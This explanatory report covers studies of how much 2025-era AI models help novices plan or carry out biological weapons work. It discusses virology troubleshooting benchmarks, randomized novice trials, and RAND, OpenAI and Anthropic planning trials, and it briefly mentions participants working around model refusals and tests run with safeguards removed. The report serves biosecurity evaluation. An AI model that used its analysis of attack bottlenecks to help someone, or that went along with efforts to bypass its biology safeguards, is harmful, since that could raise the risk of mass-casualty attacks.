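# Biological weapons uplift from AI capabilities reached by 2025

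## What uplift means and the steps between intent and attack

Biological weapons uplift is the help that an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives someone trying to obtain and use a biological weapon, beyond what that person could manage without it. These models are mostly large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks using text and often images. Nobody builds them for weapons work, but the knowledge behind vaccines and diagnostics overlaps heavily with what an attacker would need, and a model that can explain laboratory biology to a student can also explain it to an attacker.

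In 2025 two developers began to act on that possibility as a precaution. In May, Anthropic, which makes Claude, provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. In August, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treated GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met OpenAI's definition of that level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits across AI companies, compares their thresholds and concludes that the wording has converged at this lower level, but that the measurements needed to make it concrete are still missing. It remains unclear whether models of that generation really help, and whether the danger would last if models stopped improving.

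### Relative and absolute uplift

In biosecurity trials, uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI model than with only their other resources, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts other ways organisations use the word. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between successive versions of a model.

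"Uplift" also implies an improvement, and there may be none. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex experiments eight groups of computer-based biology tasks. Some participants had access to several LLMs, and others had only the internet. On one group of tasks, the internet-only participants scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.53, but the gap was too small to count as a difference.

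The amount of uplift measured depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold is defined relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Trials instead use the current internet without AI as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants avoid Google's AI summaries, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked LLMs on participants' devices and on the network. Ordinary searches now return some AI-written text, so these control groups had less help than a member of the public who never opens a chatbot. There is also no settled answer to how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without quantifying it.

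Relative uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. Absolute uplift is the first rate minus the second. Risk modellers use both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance of a successful attack with AI by the baseline chance, while *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the existing risk from the risk once a model is in use. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result. Someone whose chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a tenfold relative uplift but an absolute uplift of only 0.09 percentage points, and will still almost certainly fail.

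Zhang and colleagues report as their main result that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. But the confidence interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure rather than success rates. The adjusted accuracies were about 5% without LLMs and a little over 17% with them, a ratio closer to 3.5. This is a large effect for such trials, but the assisted novices still got more than four in five answers wrong.

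How a trial defines success matters as much as the arithmetic. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for gains in practical ability in a working laboratory, as opposed to gains in knowledge. A laboratory where people handle living material and chemicals is called a wet lab. Work there draws on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice or by watching others and that is hard to teach in writing.

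### The steps and their product

An attack begins with intent, when a person or group decides to cause harm by biological means and persists. Planning follows and depends largely on information. Acquisition means obtaining a biological agent and the materials and equipment needed to work with it. Production is the laboratory work that turns those materials into something usable, in sufficient quantity, and delivery is the exposure of people to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a simplified pathway that marks where planning gives way to physical work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides the sequence into six stages and assigns each a main type of barrier. Information is the main barrier only at the first stage, while the later ones are limited mainly by physical access, tacit knowledge and institutional controls.

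An attack needs all of these steps because none of them does harm alone. A sound plan without materials is a document, and materials in the hands of someone who cannot work with them are no weapon. For a person who already has the intent, then, the chance of carrying an attack through is the product of the chances at each remaining step:

P(success) = p(planning) × p(acquisition) × p(production) × p(delivery)

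The number of attempts in a year represents intent. Multiplying that number by P(success) gives the expected number of successful attacks that year.

The table below works through an example. All of its numbers are invented, and they estimate nothing about the real world.

| Step | No AI model | Better planning and acquisition | Better production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
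| Acquisition | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Production | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **All four steps** | **0.001** | **0.0036** | **0.0014** |

Without a model, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A model that raises the chance of success at planning to 0.9 and doubles it at acquisition brings the overall chance to 0.0036, even if it doesn't help with laboratory work. A model that helps only in the laboratory, multiplying the chance of success at production by 1.4, brings the overall chance to 0.0014. That factor of 1.4 is roughly Hong and colleagues' central estimate of how much LLM access raised novices' success at a typical laboratory task, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. Their trial left out acquisition and setting up a laboratory, so it applies only to the production row.

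Production is the bottleneck in this example because it has the lowest chance of success. Many who doubt that AI adds much to the danger make a similar claim about the real world, that hands-on laboratory work, and not information, stops most would-be attackers. If they are right, this bottleneck limits how much help with the other steps can matter. In the example, even if planning and acquisition were certain to succeed, the overall chance would be only 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100. Production also has more room for improvement than planning, since its chance could in principle rise twentyfold while the chance at planning can at most double.

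Help with the other steps can still increase the risk. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* overlooks this when it proposes a threshold that would count only uplift at the physical and tacit stages, on the ground that gains at the informational stages leave the overall chance unchanged. Under the paper's own formula, that holds only where the informational chances are already close to 1. Whether they are that high for an unaided novice has to be measured, and a model's high scores on a written test are not enough to show it.

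An increase in the probability of success from 0.001 to 0.0036 matters more when there are more attempts. Over a thousand attempts, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 3.6. Over five attempts, the most likely number of successes is zero at either probability. Deliberate biological attacks of any sophistication have been extremely rare, which is somewhat reassuring but also means that nobody can check such estimates against a record of outcomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* states this limitation and describes its stage-by-stage probabilities for biology as structured expert judgement.

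The simple product also misleads when a step can be passed by more than one route, because an attacker who fails at one may try another. If two independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19. An analyst who enters only 0.1 understates the risk by nearly half. Experts disagree on how many real routes are interchangeable, and for which attackers.

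Real steps are also not independent. Someone skilled enough to manage production is more likely than most to manage what comes after it. Multiplying the chances of passing each step gives the correct overall chance if each is the chance *given* success at all the earlier steps, but not if an analyst uses averages over a mixed population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten would-be attackers in a hundred are skilled and pass each of two steps half the time, while the other ninety never pass either. The average chance at each step is 5%, and the product of the averages is 0.25%. The share who pass both steps is 2.5%, ten times as high.

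The time each step takes also affects how many attackers reach the end. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that of the lone attackers willing to put in one month of effort, about a third would persist for three months and only 8% for a year. A model that shortened each step could therefore let more people finish without making any of them more skilful. A trial that gives every participant the same number of weeks will capture only part of that effect. Many of the biology and biosecurity specialists Righetti interviewed saw no single technical step that blocks every attempt today, and none whose removal would make success certain. Their concern was a tool that lowers several barriers at once, because the gains multiply. In the invented example, a model that improved planning, acquisition and production together would raise the total to about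 0.005, five times the starting figure.

### Novices, trained people, experts and states

The chances in any such table apply to a particular kind of person. A novice is someone with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, but each study sets its own limit. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of their 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reported backgrounds. Ten of their participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Neither group resembles a random sample of the public, and a result for one may not apply to the other.

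*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* places people with some training, roughly to master's level, above novices, followed by teams with doctorates and access to a laboratory, and then state programmes. The companies' lower thresholds concern the novice end of this scale. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new competence. A state that already has specialists and facilities may improve only modestly in relative terms, but that improvement could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for a lone amateur.

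The size of each group complicates this ranking. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide hold a doctorate in laboratory biology and could afford the equipment, and that the comparable group with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics numbers about 20 million. He assumes that 20% of the first group and 1% of the second could produce a known virus in a laboratory today, then considers a hypothetical future AI model that raises those shares to 40% and 11%. The share rises more among doctorate holders, by 20 percentage points compared with 10, but the model adds about 30,000 capable people in that group and about two million in the other. Almost none of these people would ever wish to do harm, and the estimates are one analyst's judgements with wide margins. Still, they explain why so much of the research concerns novices, even though each novice is less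 likely to succeed than someone with more training.

### Which models, and which present

The strongest evidence on novices comes from studies using models from mid-2025. When the trial by Hong and colleagues opened on 26 June 2025, participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Zhang and colleagues used much the same generation of models, plus the somewhat older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 became available halfway through their data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. "2025-level models" here means the best of this group: o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

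In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Each completed a long simulated network intrusion from start to finish in some of its attempts, which no model from before 2026 had done. More models have come out since. Progress in computer intrusion doesn't show progress in biology, but it would be odd to treat the models of mid-2025 as the current state of the art.

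This matters for any argument about a capability plateau, a lasting halt in the improvement of general-purpose AI models while their use and other technologies continue to change. A plateau "at present levels" could mean the level of mid-2025 or that of late 2026. If it means mid-2025, the trials apply directly, but the scenario is counterfactual because stronger models already exist and would have to go out of use. If it means late 2026, the scenario could still happen, but the trials describe models more than a year behind that level. In either case, people would keep learning how to get more out of the models after they stopped improving, and even if the yearly chance of an attack stayed the same, the cumulative chance would grow.

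## Virology troubleshooting on written tests

Experiments with viruses often fail, and the experimenter must work out why. A beginner in an established laboratory can ask a colleague who has seen the problem before. Someone working alone and in secret has nobody to ask, which is one reason biosecurity researchers have long treated experience as a barrier to misuse. An AI model that could give the same help as the colleague would lower that barrier. The most prominent evidence that models can do this comes from written tests in which models and virologists answer the same troubleshooting questions.

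### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the best known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by a SecureBio virologist, describes the process. The team recruited people with at least a year of graduate-level virology research, partly by approaching them at a scientific conference. The recruits had almost six years on average, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. SecureBio also tried the questions on non-experts with web search and discarded any they could answer, which left 322. These cover methods with some potential for misuse and others closely related to them, but exclude general molecular biology and a small amount of material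 that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

Each question describes a laboratory situation, and the respondent has to say what went wrong or what to do next. Images accompany 221 of the 322 questions. Virologists often diagnose problems by eye, and they usually consult colleagues by showing them a picture of the cells. A text-only test would have to describe the picture in words, and the description would contain part of the diagnosis.

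The comparison between models and experts uses a multiple-response format, though the questions also exist in an open-ended form. According to Zhang and colleagues, each question presents four to ten statements, and the respondent has to identify all the true ones. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With five statements, random guessing succeeds once in 32 attempts, and a person who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets only about 22% of the questions right. Someone can therefore know a lot of virology and still score low on this test.

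For the human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions from those areas. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues.

### Scores since 2024

The virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions chosen for them, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test. Because these were different sets of questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on only the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which put it in the 81st percentile of the experts, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, in the 75th. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

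Experts probably do so badly on questions written by other experts because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and a single virologist often disagrees with them. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains the views of a great many specialists, so a model's answer resembles a vote among them. Some of the keys may also be wrong, and SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with them. But errors in the key would normally lower everyone's score. They could explain the models' lead only if models shared the question writers' mistakes more often than other virologists did.

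The ban on consulting colleagues matters more for interpreting the result. SecureBio's virologist recalls that much of his doctoral laboratory work involved seeking advice from several people who had spent years on a particular technique. The test compares a model with one virologist working alone for half an hour, and a research group would presumably do better. The 94% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether models can replace a laboratory's collective experience. For the risk from isolated attackers, the more relevant comparison is with having no expert to ask, and in that situation even a middling adviser could help considerably.

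Scores have kept rising. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, a version of OpenAI's newest flagship model with some safeguards switched off scored about 61% on VCT. It scored about the same on VCT-v2, a revision meant to make shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably explain little of the result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored similarly, and the expert baseline is 21.6%. The new OpenAI model scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, and did slightly worse than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other biology tests. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed and sees no distinct step up in biological capability.

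Scores of this kind depend on how testers treat refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, so its figures measure what a model can answer and are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get from it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports an unusually clean comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, but refuses fewer biology questions. On a written test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. The 15-point difference therefore reflects what OpenAI allows the model to answer. Smaller testing choices also affect scores. SecureBio's score for GPT-6 Astra on another biology test fell from 61.6% to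 59.2% once OpenAI corrected for web search, which had been on for that model but off for the models it was compared with.

VCT is one test by one organisation, so its results may not hold on other tests. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight benchmarks and reached the conclusion in its title. Zhang and colleagues cite it among studies in which models match or sometimes exceed human experts. SecureBio's public dashboard now covers more than a dozen measures and models from nine companies, and there too the leading models have passed the expert baselines and continue to improve. By late 2026 it was hard to dispute that models answer written questions about practical biology better than most individual specialists do, but there is still disagreement about what follows from that.

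### Novices with and without models

A model's own score measures how well it answers when given a complete question. Finding out whether an untrained person can get the same answer from it requires a study with human participants. Zhang and colleagues ran one using eight task sets, including VCT. Several of the researchers work at SecureBio, so the study is not independent of VCT's developers.

The ten participants from non-technical backgrounds worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks without. The 47 with technical training did the coding and long design tasks, usually one each, and worked either with LLMs or without them throughout. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a question from VCT or from three similar tests, four hours for a question from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic problems), five or six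 hours for tasks from two other sets, and 13 hours for the longest exercise. Those in the LLM condition could use several models and compare their answers. Earlier studies of this type had typically given eight to ten people a single model for a shorter period.

The overall odds ratio was 4.16, but the gain varied between task sets. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with LLMs. On a test of practical problems in handling human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. With LLMs, participants' provisional answers improved over the session on most task sets, but without them the answers hardly improved, which suggests that more time would not have closed the gap.

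LLMs brought no gain on only one task set, the 13-hour exercise. Zhang and colleagues point out that they had given every participant the key published paper, so the exercise tested reading the right source rather than finding it. If that explains the result, a good part of what models offer novices is help with finding and assembling knowledge, and the benefit shrinks once someone has the right document. The evidence for this is thin, however, because only about 15 people did the exercise, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

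Two features of the design probably make the relative gain on VCT look larger than it would be for ordinary laboratory problems. First, SecureBio had already discarded every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so novices who could only search the web were almost guaranteed a very low score. Many real problems are of the kind that SecureBio removed, and a search engine is enough to solve them. Second, most participants in the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues rightly mention this as a protection against cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to spend an hour and a half on a frustrating search. Both points concern the baseline, so neither casts doubt on the score that novices reached with LLMs.

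LLM-assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which expert results were available. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on VCT, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the human pathogen test. Experts did better on a test of general molecular biology technique, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The conditions were unequal, however. Novices had 90 minutes per question on these three tests, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no LLMs. The study did not include experts with LLMs, who would be the natural comparison for judging whether expertise still matters.

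The all-or-nothing scoring also complicates these comparisons. The table below converts each VCT score into the per-statement accuracy that would produce it, assuming that every question has five statements and that respondents judge each one independently. Neither assumption is strictly true, and the novices answered only 60 of the 322 questions, so the figures in the last column are rough estimates.

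| Who answered | VCT score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3.1% | 50% |
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | 74% |
| Novices with LLMs | 27.7% | 77% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | about 61% | 91% |

By this measure, novices with only the internet were barely better than chance, and LLMs brought them to about the level of a specialist. The gap between o3 and the virologists looks smaller, since doubling the score corresponds to 11 percentage points per statement. Which column matters more depends on the experiment, because one wrong belief out of five can delay the work by a month or have no effect.

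### Why models alone beat the people using them

Novices with LLMs often did worse than the LLMs would have done alone. On the molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%, so copying such a model's answers would have nearly doubled the average novice's score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the novices scored 42.2% and the models alone scored 60.5%.

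According to their notes, most participants (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking requires some ability to recognise a right answer, which these participants mostly lacked. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, although other differences between participants may explain this correlation.

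Results on Humanity's Last Exam seem to point in the opposite direction. Assisted novices scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model alone at 21.1%, which Zhang and colleagues take to suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended problems. But the comparison rests on only 18 questions, each answered by one participant, so 27.8% is five right answers and the best model's score is about four. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that test early. It is safer to set this result aside.

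The gap shows that novices in 2025 left much of the available help unused. The same models could have supported much higher scores, so uplift could still rise during a plateau in model capabilities as people learn when to trust a model and how to question it. However, the models' own scores are not a reliable guide to the level users will eventually reach in practice. Copying the model's answer works on a test because somebody has already written the question and a wrong answer only loses a mark. In a laboratory, users have to write the question themselves, and deferring completely to the model would carry its mistakes into the experiment.

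### From a written question to a failed experiment

Whoever writes a VCT question knows which details matter. If the question mentions that an untreated control sample also failed, someone thought to include a control, checked it and realised that its failure was informative. Much of the diagnosis has been done by then. A novice whose experiment has failed may not have run the control, or may tell a model only that "it didn't work" and leave out the one detail that would have identified the problem. They may also fail to notice that anything has gone wrong, and so not ask for help.

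The images only partly address this. A model that reads a photograph correctly does some of the observing itself, which is a real advance over a text-only test. But an expert chose to take that photograph at that stage of the experiment and attach it to the question.

In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues similarly argue that most biology benchmarks are too narrow and too dependent on recall to represent ambiguous real work. Their benchmark, from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, has 750 expert-written research tasks. On 6 November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks built with Ligo, a biotechnology firm that designs enzymes. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, earlier benchmarks relied on images selected for scientific papers and could miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that make daily work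 ambiguous. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) says the new tasks use the ordinary output of real experiments, including photographs of culture plates, microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in places. The tasks cover everyday laboratory science rather than virology in particular, but they test the interpretation of evidence, which VCT questions partly supply in advance.

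*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a small benchmark from September 2026 that is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests how well AI agents act on evidence as well as how well they read it. Agents are models that can work through files and carry out tasks in several steps. The benchmark uses 20 decision points from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. For each one, the agents received everything the laboratory had known at the time, but not what it decided next. Biologists had checked the tasks, each of which had 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that involved identifying what something was and 21% on those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of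 the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra got all five right. In one case, four of the five agents had already designed the right experiment but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably apply it.

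Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, offers to produce tasks like these for AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models need them. Each agent attempted each task only once, the uncertainty range for the best scores is roughly 33% to 49%, and the hint experiment consists of five runs. The criteria also treat one laboratory's decision as correct, though another competent group might have chosen differently. The exact scores therefore deserve little weight, but the difference between interpreting and choosing is harder to dismiss, because agents from several developers tended to fail on the same criteria, and 45% of the criteria were met by none of the five agents.

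If that pattern holds, it supports the objection to VCT. Someone who knew the answer wrote the added sentence, which directed the model's attention to what mattered. Expert-written troubleshooting questions do much the same. A model can therefore score 61% on such questions and still miss what matters in a folder of unsorted records, and the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to have been better at this than their successors. The finding is also somewhat concerning, because the hints contained no new biology. A user with modest training, who knows that controls matter and can tell a suspicious result from an ordinary one, might often be able to provide such hints. This fits the suggestion that people with a basic education in biology gain more from models than complete beginners do.

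SecureBio accepts that asking questions as detailed as those in VCT already requires considerable familiarity with the subject, at least to some degree. It replies that a person can acquire much of that familiarity from tutorials, manuals and the same models, which will explain the basics at whatever length is needed. These resources take a learner to the point where written instructions stop helping. VCT tests the problems that come next, which practising virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance. If those are the problems that defeat most beginners, a model that solves them removes an obstacle that textbooks cannot, even if it does nothing about the earlier ones.

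This is a persuasive account of why troubleshooting is worth measuring. It also suggests that the term "tacit knowledge" is often used too broadly. Some of what virologists regard as tacit is written down, scattered across papers, patents and online forums, and models have put it together. But any question with a written answer key tests knowledge that can be put into words. Steady hands, a sense of what healthy cells look like and the habit of noticing small changes are tacit in a stricter sense, and VCT scores don't measure how much of that a novice can do without.

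The reply also assumes that a novice will reach the difficult problem and recognise it. Even trained people had been slow to rely on models in this way. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model as good as they were would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none were using LLMs in their work at the time. SecureBio planned to follow the written test with studies of whether AI assistance improves real experiments. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by SecureBio evaluator Cai, covers checks of AI-written protocols in working laboratories. For novices, the most direct evidence so far is the randomized laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

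## Planning how to acquire a biological agent

Before an attacker has an experiment to troubleshoot, they have to work out what steps to take, in what order, and how to obtain what each one needs. A model could help by gathering and organizing scattered information and pointing out what a beginner has missed. Planning involves no lab work, so researchers can study it without anyone handling dangerous material.

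In a planning trial, participants write a plan or answer written questions about parts of one, without obtaining or making anything. Some have access to a model and others don't, but all get the same assignment and time limit. Specialists then score the work against a rubric that lists the steps and details a workable plan would contain.

The organisers keep the rubric confidential because a list of everything a good plan contains would give away most of the plan. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the points went to what would matter most in practice. As with written tests, the result also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on.

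### Two trials with models from 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial, a red-team exercise in which researchers play the part of an adversary. Twelve teams of three people each wrote a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had an LLM, a different one for each team. Both LLMs were available in the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. RAND aimed to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to LLMs in every team, so the participants were not novices working alone.

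Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then scored them again. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which penalises a plan that is good on one measure and very poor on the other. Plans written with an LLM averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if LLM access made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 64% of the time. No plan scored high enough to be rated satisfactory.

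Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Their scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, and this spread implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little experience of biology or LLMs, and these finished last and third from last among the 15 teams even though they had a model. Another extra team, expert in LLMs but not in biology, came first with 5.24. Its chat records suggested that the biological part of its plan came more from careful reading of published research than from the model. However, fewer specialists scored this plan, and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

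Refusals also limited the trial. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but in small pieces, and some of its users spent a lot of time checking the answers. The result therefore applies to two 2023 products with their safeguards on. It doesn't distinguish information the models lacked from information their safeguards blocked.

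OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a larger trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Each participant completed five short tasks rather than one long plan, with one task for each stage from the first idea to release. Every task concerned a different agent and process, so the answers could not add up to a usable plan. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

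GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Some of the gain in completeness may reflect only how much people wrote down, since models produce long answers and people searching the web do not record everything they find. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks easier.

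None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome examined. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, only a very large effect could have passed the stricter test. The trial is therefore better described as inconclusive than as evidence that GPT-4 did not help.

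The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the same figures don't establish that experts gain more from a model than students do. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts also asked more detailed questions, and the trial's results don't establish which difference mattered more. Neither version could browse the web, which most chatbots now do routinely.

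OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information participants could find using only the internet. Because biological attacks have remained rare even though this information is available, OpenAI suggested that laboratory access and relevant expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. This is the wet-lab bottleneck argument, which OpenAI's trial did not test because it covered only information.

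### Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a much larger effect in a trial of these newer models with safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had one of the Claude models, including its extended reasoning mode and research tool. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside contractors. Deloitte, a consulting firm with biosecurity staff, scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

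Anthropic calls this a bioweapons acquisition trial, but in its summary it describes the task as an end-to-end plan for making a weapon. The trial therefore also tested planning for the steps after acquiring an agent.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 |
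| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 |

Anthropic calculated the ratios, and they are consistent with the 1.68 and 2.52 obtained by dividing the rounded scores. Every participant also had what Anthropic calls critical failures, presumably errors that would stop the plan from working. Anthropic's later essay *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of these failures than the control group's plans.

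Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures mean, which makes it unclear how firm these results are. If they are standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores varied, the 38-point gap for Opus 4 is about six times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the gap is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline, and the gap for Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from which group. The groups were so small that one or two unusually capable people could noticeably shift a group's average.

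Anthropic presents its result as an update to RAND's and attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, but the two trials also differed in almost every other way. RAND's participants worked in mixed teams for up to 80 hours each, using models with safeguards, and its specialists judged whether each plan was feasible as a whole. Anthropic's participants had two days and unrestricted models, and were scored on a rubric that gave credit for each step. People with more time and a biologist on the team need a model less, so RAND might have found a smaller effect than Anthropic did even with Opus 4.

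Anthropic's own series offers a better comparison. Under the same updated rubric, the ratio was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months before Opus 4, 1.70 for Sonnet 4, and 2.53 for Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 that Anthropic tested was an early version, probably weaker than the released one. The ratios rise in the same order as the models' general ability. Three small groups cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that trial design does not fully explain the gap between 2023 and 2025.

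### What the developers decided

Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven percentage points above the Opus 4 group's score.

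Opus 4's other test results were mixed. It also attempted two long virology tasks without human help. It scored 0.83 on one, just above the 0.80 at which Anthropic would treat the capability as present, and 0.72 on the other, in the range that called for further testing. Deloitte's red-teamers saw substantially greater risk in parts of the pathway to a weapon, but also saw the model make critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, slightly fewer than its predecessor and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

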